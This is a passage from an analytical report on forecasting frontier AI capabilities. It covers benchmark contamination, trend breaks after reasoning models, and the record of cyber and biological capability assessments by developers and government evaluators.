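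A law that relies on a compute threshold therefore has a firmer basis for abilities that depend mostly on knowledge. A table of the scores expected at each level of compute can go out of date within months for abilities that improve as mathematics did. Coding and hacking may well improve in the same way, because a computer can check the results and developers can use those checks in reinforcement learning, but Zhang and colleagues did not test either.

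### Models that have practised for the test

All these comparisons assume that a benchmark score means the same thing for an old model as for a new one. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) gives strong evidence that this assumption is false. Since late 2023, developers have increasingly added question-and-answer material to pretraining, or chosen their training text by how much it raises benchmark scores. Models built this way have been trained on the kind of task in the benchmark, even if they have not seen the actual test questions.

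Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Fine-tuning only the older models produced a similar gap, which supports the view that practice caused the original one.

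The researchers also changed the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no advantage when scored by the probability they gave each possible answer, but they did have one when asked to pick a letter from options A to D. On MMLU, switching from lettered options to answer probabilities removed the newer models' advantage. The newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

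Practice also lowered the amount of training compute at which an ability seemed to emerge. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² FLOPs. After practice on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a 17-fold reduction. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that equals about 21 months of growth. A model that scores at chance may therefore need only a small amount of further training to score much higher, as Snell and colleagues also found.

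Differences in efficiency between model families may largely reflect how much each family was trained on tasks like those in the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest in a comment on Ruan and colleagues' method. This is a problem for observational scaling, because a forecaster who takes the scores of a model with more of this training at face value will overestimate its performance on a dangerous task it was not trained on.

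They propose giving every model the same practice before testing it. Like Snell and colleagues' method, this requires fine-tuning, so it can't be used with most closed models or for many dangerous tasks.

Some evidence suggests that the problem does not make these forecasts useless. Ruan and colleagues' formulas still worked for later models, including members of the Llama and Qwen families, whose developers had used some of these practices. Zhang and colleagues looked for a related problem, inflated scores on a mathematics competition from February 2025. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than their scores on an older mathematics test implied, but the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.15). Their check would not detect the effect of general practice at mathematics, which would raise both scores.

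### What outsiders can forecast

Observational forecasts require little testing. Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same curves from 12 well-chosen models as from 47, and Zhang and colleagues needed only about a fifth of the full testing budget. A university group could write a new test of a dangerous skill, run it on a dozen open models, and use published benchmark scores to estimate how a closed model would score on it. If the closed model then scored far below the estimate, the group would have reason to suspect weak elicitation.

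Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using benchmark scores to predict a new model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model's help than without it. Trials with human volunteers can take months, so they suggest running a full trial when the predicted uplift passes a set limit. They have not tested the idea. A few trials could not determine separate weights for a dozen benchmarks, so a forecaster would probably have to reduce the benchmarks to one or two components first.

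Public training records are also useful for forecasting. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network entirely on public training runs to predict scores. Its 80% prediction intervals contained the true score 78% of the time. But the network needs scores from early in training, which companies rarely publish.

Estimating a model that falls between known models is much easier than predicting one beyond the best of them. Suppose a dangerous test has 100 questions, and two models that are two units apart in general ability get 1 and 4 of them right. A forecaster draws an S-shaped curve through both points, assuming a top score of 100%. The stronger model could easily have got 3 or 6 by luck, which would change the forecasts as follows:

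| Stronger model's score | Forecast halfway between the two models | Forecast four units beyond the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.7% | 22% |
| 4% | 2.0% | 41% |
| 6% | 2.5% | 72% |

Three extra correct answers barely change the estimate between the two models, but they more than triple the forecast for the future model. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their boundary only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered. Forecasters who want warning of a new danger have to extrapolate beyond that range, and outsiders have to extrapolate further because companies often don't release their strongest models.

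## Changes in training method that broke earlier trends

Every forecast from earlier models depends on developers continuing to train models in roughly the same way. In late 2024, developers began to train their best models differently, and over the next two years the leading models improved about twice as fast as before. Anyone who had extended the old trends would have expected new abilities to arrive much later than they did.

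A curve can fit the past perfectly and still fail like this. As a simplification, let a model's score depend on three quantities:

$$\text{score} = a + b\log_{10} C + c\log_{10} R + d\log_{10} T$$

*C* is pretraining compute, *R* is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and *T* is the number of tokens the model writes before it answers. If *R* and *T* are about the same for every model in the sample, a forecaster can estimate *b* but not *c* or *d*. When a developer then multiplies *R* by 100, the score rises by 2*c*, an amount the forecaster can't estimate from that sample. Adding more models of the old kind would make the estimate of *b* more precise but wouldn't help estimate *c*.

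### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, either by comparing them with a known answer or by running the code. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way write long chains of reasoning in which they try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, so each answer takes much more computing. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and extra computing per answer all arrived within a few months. A chart of scores over time therefore can't separate their effects.

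Reinforcement learning compute could also grow faster than pretraining compute because it started from a small base. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that more compute improved performance in reinforcement learning, as it had in pretraining. For its o3 model, the company had increased both training compute and reasoning by another factor of ten. o3 came out seven months after o1-preview, whereas a tenfold increase takes 17 months at fivefold growth a year.

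The gains were very uneven. In Blocksworld, a model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and a harder version disguises the puzzle by changing the words. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* cites tests by Valmeekam and colleagues in which earlier models solved at most 57.6% of the plain puzzles and 4.3% of the disguised ones. o1-preview solved 97.8% and 52.8%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2% and GPT-4o 9%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, also reached 21%.

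### A jump and a steeper slope

Broad indices average out this unevenness. The ECI has no natural unit, so its scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested how well eight curves predicted later results on four measures of ability. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted the scores of later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, a pair of straight lines ranked first, with one line for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

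Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the study does not prove that progress broke at a single moment. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the time horizon's to October. As a forecasting tool, the winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because drawing it requires knowing that reasoning models will form a separate group, which nobody could have known for certain in mid-2024.

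Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. When o1-mini came out, the two fitted lines were at 132.6 and 137.3, a jump of about 4.7 points, or nearly nine months of progress at the old pace. Ivanov quotes a newer Epoch estimate of 16.6 points a year. Part of the increase may come from a change in how Epoch calculates the index, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

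Five of the ten models behind the 6-point slope came out after o1-preview, so forecasters could not have used their scores beforehand. A straight line through the first five models, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rises by about 2.3 points a year. That figure is rough because most of the scores are uncertain by several points, but a forecaster who drew that line in the summer of 2024 would have been even further off than Epoch's chart suggests.

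METR's time horizon also began to grow faster. METR times skilled people on software tasks, fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's success rate to the human time, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks, added longer ones and compared the results:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
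|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models before 2023, the last column relies on the old estimates. The doubling time shortens in both columns as the starting date gets later, so the new tasks affected the size of the acceleration but did not create it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of one hour. A doubling time of 196 days implied that the best model nine months later would have a horizon of about 2.6 hours. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 5.3 hours, and even the low end of the estimate's interval, 2.8 hours, was above the projection.

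When the trend speeds up, models also reach a test's upper limit sooner. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. At the old rate, the time horizon would have taken about ten months to rise from 5.3 hours to 16. METR added the warning in May 2026, less than six months after Opus 4.5 came out.

### Why mathematics and code gained most

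Epoch's fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML tests whether models can write working code for unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at work under such tight limits. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. The result is therefore only weak evidence that some abilities kept improving at their old pace.

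The measures that did accelerate depend heavily on mathematics and programming. Companies tried to improve both, and because answers can be checked automatically, reinforcement learning has plenty of graded attempts to learn from. Far fewer are available for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, for example, that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

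An evaluator should therefore ask whether a computer can check success at the dangerous task. If it can, as with breaking into a simulated server, the ability may improve faster than a general index. If success depends on a slow laboratory experiment, the index may overstate progress on the task.

### What pretraining loss missed

Pretraining loss could not reflect this change in training method. It does not include the effects of reinforcement learning, and overfeed.news quotes OpenAI as saying that written reasoning does not reduce it.

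In Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, at almost the same loss. Epoch's own index gives 128.8 and 147.1, so the gap does not depend on Anthropic's calculations. Those 18 points took 11 months, when at the old rate of progress they would have taken nearly three years. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage.

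DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison. The company built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3 and released it less than four weeks after V3. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch's index, and R1 scores 139.7. Since both models had the same pretraining, the 6.6-point gain must have come from later training and longer answers.

To estimate how much progress loss misses in general, Ivanov combined the loss figures for the 19 open-weight reasoning models with their ECI scores and release dates, which run from January 2025 to July 2026. The models had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a simple formula to them:

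$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

The constant *c*, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (35–75%).

Those 6.9 points are about as much as the whole frontier gained each year before reasoning models. Ivanov points out that if the leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. But Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially under such a limit. It would push companies towards other methods, which might increase the gain at fixed loss.

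### How each change cuts lead time

A jump in level and a change in slope take away lead time in different ways. Imagine a safety team that expects a dangerous ability to appear *D* points above today's best ECI score. If scores rise by *s* points a year, the team has *D*/*s* years. A jump of *J* points removes *J*/*s* years, however distant the threshold is (provided the jump does not pass it). If the slope changes from *s* to a steeper *s*′, the loss is

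$$D\left(\frac{1}{s}-\frac{1}{s'}\right)$$

which grows with distance. Epoch's fitted lines have slopes of 6.4 and 14.2 points a year, and the jump was 4.7 points. With those values, the team would have this much time left:

| Distance to the threshold | Old trend | Jump only | Steeper slope only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 9 months | under 1 month | 4 months | about a week |
| 10 points | 19 months | 10 months | 8 months | 4 months |
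| 20 points | 38 months | 29 months | 17 months | 13 months |
| 30 points | 56 months | 47 months | 25 months | 21 months |

A sudden jump in scores is worst for lead time when the threshold is close. If the threshold had been four points away, the new method would have carried models past it at once. For thresholds more than about nine points away, the steeper slope reduces lead time more than the jump does.

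A steeper slope is also harder to notice at first. Epoch's 90% range for the next record score on the old trend extends about 5 points above the trend line. If only the slope had changed, a typical record model would have stayed inside that range for about eight months. The jump made the break visible sooner, but not immediately. The score of o1-mini, 136.6, was still just inside the range, but the full o1 scored 142.7 three months later, well outside it. These scores and ranges were not available at the time because Epoch calculated them afterwards.

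### How much notice forecasters had

Published research had already suggested that reasoning and extra computing per answer could improve results. In 2021, OpenAI researchers had a model with 6 billion parameters write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and trained a second model to pick the best. Together, the two models slightly outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that answered once. By 2022, researchers knew that large models did better when prompted to write out their reasoning. In August 2024, a month before o1-preview, Charlie Snell and colleagues reported that extra computing at answer time could let a model beat one 14 times its size on some mathematics problems.

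None of this told outsiders how large the gain would be or when it would come. Even OpenAI's charts for o1 left the size of the advance unclear. They plot performance against the logarithm of compute, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that older models produce similar curves when given more attempts at each problem. Its author guesses, partly because o1 took so long to develop, that it does better than such brute force, but finds little evidence for this in OpenAI's figures.

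Those older curves might still have been useful as an early sign. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever already works occasionally, so it has something to reward if a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, but not if the model never solves it. An evaluator who had measured success over many attempts could have reasonably guessed which abilities would improve first, though not when.

Some forecasters were slow to adjust even after the change. Pimpale and colleagues' hacking forecast, which proved far too low, came five months after o1-preview but still relied almost entirely on older models. A month later, in March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and colleagues at METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but added that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Faster growth turned out to be a better guide to the following year than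 the seven-month trend. Epoch's formal comparison of curves came 19 months after o1-preview, when the best ECI score had already risen by more than 20 points. A safety team that waited for that much statistical confidence would have lost most of its time to prepare.

### A possible second break

Developers did not all speed up at the same time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues, in a comment from late 2026, that the 2024 break occurred in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models kept to a steady trend until late 2025, then began improving about twice as fast. Epoch's scores fit this description. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then by about 23 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

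On this view, the later break may just be Anthropic getting the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. nostalgebraist notes that the two accelerations did not multiply. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, so the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did originally.

After examining Anthropic's internal evidence, METR concluded instead that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

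The published scores are also consistent with a jump followed by a steeper slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the points fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR argues in its assessment against a jump alone, but not against this combination.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, other companies that adopt the method late can expect a one-off rise in their pace, to roughly double, judging by the records of OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI research by AI systems is the main cause, the pace could keep rising as each generation of models speeds up work on the next. A further acceleration at either company, without a new training method to explain it, would favour METR's account.

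## The record of cyber capability assessments

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld the first of its Mythos models from general release, largely because of how well it could hack. By then, evaluators had been testing models' hacking ability for more than two years, so their results show how much warning such tests give in practice.

Cyber capability assessments rely on a few kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must carry out a whole attack. In an exploit test, the model is given a known flaw in real software and must write an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of the flaw.

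### From beginner to expert tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Apprentice-level tasks require one to three years of cybersecurity experience. The best models solved just over 10% of these in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Expert-level tasks require ten years or more, and no model could complete one before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

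Sorting tasks this way gives some warning, because models usually master the easier levels first, but it does not show how long they will take to master the next one. To estimate the pace, AISI measures time horizons as METR does, but for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

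Going from 15-minute tasks to 8-hour tasks takes five doublings, which is 40 months at the older rate and about 24 at the newer one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could handle 16-minute tasks. Mythos Preview, announced about six months later, completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours, and did so on every attempt. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the speed of progress, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time and six tasks are very few. Even so, a government that had planned around either doubling time would have expected this performance much later.

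### OpenAI's first cyber threshold

OpenAI's safety framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking on a large scale. In November 2025, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with that model, rated it below High but predicted that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". OpenAI repeated the prediction for GPT-5.2-Codex. On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity.

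This is the clearest successful warning in the cyber record. OpenAI made it publicly, and it came true in less than three months. That is still a short lead time, since OpenAI says the safeguards it launched in February took months of work.

The warning did not come from a smooth curve on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives these scores:

| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
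|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber range scenarios passed | 60% | 53% | 80% |
| CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | not given | 87% | 90% |

A forecaster who extrapolated from the first two models' range scores would have expected no progress. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex lacked consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench, but the two models' scores on that benchmark differ by only about one problem out of 34.

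OpenAI calls its pass marks canary thresholds. It regards passing all of them as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and it takes precautions when a model passes, without waiting for proof that the model is High. This builds in a safety margin. GPT-5.3-Codex may well have passed without being High, since it solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, a harder test from the security company Irregular that covers multi-stage attacks.

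### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, it announced that only selected organisations would get access, mainly to secure important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic states that its safety policy did not require this restriction. 7 April is the nearest equivalent to the date of OpenAI's High rating, but Anthropic was acting on its test findings rather than a formal cyber threshold.

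Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out only two months earlier. The two models compare as follows, with the Firefox figures taken from Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026):

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
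|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 67% | 83% |
| Average steps completed on AISI's 32-step range | 16 | 22 |
| Full completions of that range, in ten attempts | 0 | 3 |
| Working exploits for the Firefox browser's code engine, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |

The first two rows show a large but unremarkable improvement. In the last two, which count only complete successes, the model goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding often. Schaeffer and colleagues described the same pattern in arithmetic, although here an attacker does need complete success.

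The change was also narrower than the figure of 181 suggests. In a later version of the Firefox test, with 250 trials, Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. That is a fourfold improvement, compared with about ninetyfold in the number of successful attempts.

Scores jumped again after further training of the same model. In April, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had yet completed. By May, a newer version had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the 32-step range in six of ten.

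### Whether anyone could have seen Mythos coming

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the best estimate of how surprising Mythos Preview was. Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a cyber version of its capabilities index, then compared new models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

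On that trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived in about November 2026. A company that had planned its safeguards for then would have been seven months late, and one that had planned for the earliest date in the interval would still have been three months late.

However, nobody could have drawn Epoch's chart in March 2026, because much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two tests that came out later. The public evidence on exploitation at the time was reassuring. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". This was accurate about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's staff were already using an early version of Mythos Preview.

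Some observers think there were earlier signs of Mythos's cyber capabilities. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, argues that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was already a notable jump. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks Mythos was on trend given its larger size and the time that had passed, but adds that the renewed ability to build larger models was itself effectively a trend break. Outsiders could have used this trend to anticipate Mythos only if they had known about the larger model.

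Opus 4.6 could already find flaws, which is half of the job, and it had produced two working exploits. Both results were usable clues that better hacking might follow. Hu and colleagues showed with PassUntil that success rates this low can be an early sign of later ability if evaluators track them across several models. Anthropic has published only the one rate for Opus 4.6, so outsiders could not tell how fast it was rising. The earlier scores therefore justified expecting much better hacking within about a year, but not within two months.

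Progress then slowed, at least for a while. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. This fits a one-off jump better than a permanently faster pace, but two months is too short to be sure.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic had also described a leap in the model's ability to find flaws, but Epoch AI was less convinced by this claim. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so organisations were also searching far harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

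The best check was on curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This advantage can matter a great deal in practice because people have to check every report.

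Epoch could not settle the question with a benchmark because every public test of finding flaws in source code was saturated. Models may have reached expert level at this task during 2025 without any public score to show when.

### How saturated tests destroy lead time

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that a stronger model can hardly do better. Cybench, the set of hacking challenges in Pimpale and colleagues' forecast, became saturated in about a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 17% in early 2025. Later that year, GPT-5 scored 73.5% in tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI World reports that by February 2026 Anthropic had declared the test saturated in its system card for Opus 4.6. One of the best-known hacking tests was therefore no longer informative when the largest jump on record came two months later.

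An evaluator who sees two models get perfect scores can miss a large improvement from one to the other. Anthropic uses 35 of the Cybench challenges. A model that solves each one 98% of the time will get all 35 right in about half of its attempts at the test, while a model that solves each one 99.9% of the time will nearly always do so. On the log-odds scale used for hinted scaling laws, the difference between these two models is as large as the difference between one that scores 18% and one that scores 82%.

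Saturation also confused the debate over Mythos. Some critics argued that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos. According to Epoch AI, they relied partly on results for an early version of Mythos Preview and partly on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

An evaluator can keep an old test useful by making it artificially harder. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on its main suite because success rates without the limit are now too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes new results comparable with old ones, but the new results understate what a model can do for an attacker who uses more tokens. AISI allows 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expects that recent models would do better with more.

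The alternative is to build new tests. ExploitBench divides exploitation into 16 steps and gives credit for each, so it can measure progress before a model produces a complete exploit. In June, Epoch AI listed it among the new tests that still had room for higher scores. By 1 September, less than 12 weeks later, OpenAI's Astra had scored 100%.

OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, and built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists these results:

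| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| OpenAI's version with newer flaws | 11.5% | 39% |

The new version can distinguish between stronger models again, but it has scores for only two OpenAI models, which is too few to fit a meaningful trend. Every replacement test can measure the next model but lacks the earlier scores that a forecaster would need to predict that model's result.

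Evaluators are also moving towards tasks that resemble real attacks. AISI is building ranges with active defenders, since its existing ranges have no defenders and impose no penalty for setting off alarms. Anthropic now puts more weight on work with real software. It concedes that its capability assessments rely increasingly on subjective judgement, which is harder to track over time than a score.

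### OpenAI's second threshold

The lack of usable trends may help explain why OpenAI had so little notice that a model might reach its next threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of test results. It had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days after the announcement and released the model on 3 September.

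OpenAI had warned the public about the High threshold two models in advance. The August announcement concerned a model that already existed, so it gave OpenAI time to prepare for releasing the model but not for having it in-house. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Only six months had passed since OpenAI's first High rating.

Outside testing gave slightly different results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts, however, had obtained working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two groups may have meant different things by "hardened", and the Critical rating depends on what that word means. Astra scored 100% in two of three categories on Irregular's older single-skill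 tests, so those tests could not help resolve the difference.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the open-weight gap

A developer can restrict a closed model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Defenders therefore also have lead time between the first closed model with an ability and the first open one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts this gap at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the gap held, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its result does not show whether open models will reproduce Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

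In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on AISI's cyber range, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it scored 32% but did not produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the best models produced one for about 20 of them.

Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. To limit misuse, the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. It also measured the effect, which developers rarely do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own exploit test:

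| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the hacking data reduced the model's 57-point gain by 9.5 points. On the log-odds scale, which accounts for the test's maximum score, the reduction was about a quarter of the gain. Most of the ability evidently came from general training in coding and similar work, so filtering out obvious hacking material delays it only slightly. The test is Moonshot's own, so these figures can't be used to judge how close the model came to Mythos Preview.

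*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. A forecast from pretraining loss would therefore have missed most of the change. Moonshot saw hacking ability rise steadily as it scaled up post-training, and could have used that curve as a warning. Outsiders saw only two models, 14 weeks apart. Their best clue was K3's partial credit on ExploitBench, which showed in July that K3 was already about a third of the way to the exploits it could not yet complete.

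## The record of biological capability assessments

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a simulated network, but they can't safely test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, so they rely on substitutes. They give models exams on laboratory knowledge and run trials in which volunteers attempt harmless tasks with or without a model's help. By 2025 the best models were beating experts on some of these exams, but the largest laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit for novices. Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their safeguards before that trial finished.

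### Exams in laboratory knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has questions about fixing practical problems in virology experiments. Each question offers several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true one and no others. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts working without a language model averaged 22.2%. The leading reasoning model of the time outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

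The biosecurity organisation SecureBio used the same method to write the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which it keeps private. Experts score about 31% on it. The models that Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested in 2025 averaged 41%. As of November 2026, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) listed 13 models with scores from 48.3% to 61%, and only one percentage point separated the top five. All 13 scored well above the experts, so beating the expert score no longer distinguishes these models.

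Scoring higher than people on an exam had already proved a poor sign of danger. OpenAI uses a set of 350 virology questions on which people average 40%. GPT-4o gets about 41%, yet OpenAI rated its biological threat level Low in 2024. Deep research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, scored 62% in February 2025, and OpenAI rated it Medium. Experts still did better than deep research on some other tests, including one on explaining how to fix a faulty laboratory protocol, where the median PhD scientist scored 42% and deep research scored 28%.

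### From warning to safeguards

OpenAI's main biological threshold is called High. In OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a model reaches it if it could meaningfully help novices with basic training to create biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's equivalent threshold triggers AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft. The two companies' statements and decisions ran as follows:

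| Date | Model | Statement or decision |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Does not need ASL-3, but models in the near future might |
| 25 February 2025 | Deep research | Medium, but OpenAI's models are "on the cusp" of High |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Below High |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 |
| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI's upcoming models | Expected to reach High |
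| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treats it as High |

Anthropic's notice was about three months. OpenAI's was almost five months from its first warning, but only 29 days from its more definite second one. Both companies had begun preparing before they made their decisions. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started work on its safeguards while its newest model still did not need them. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges and more than 100 security controls. OpenAI was already running early versions of its safeguards on o3.

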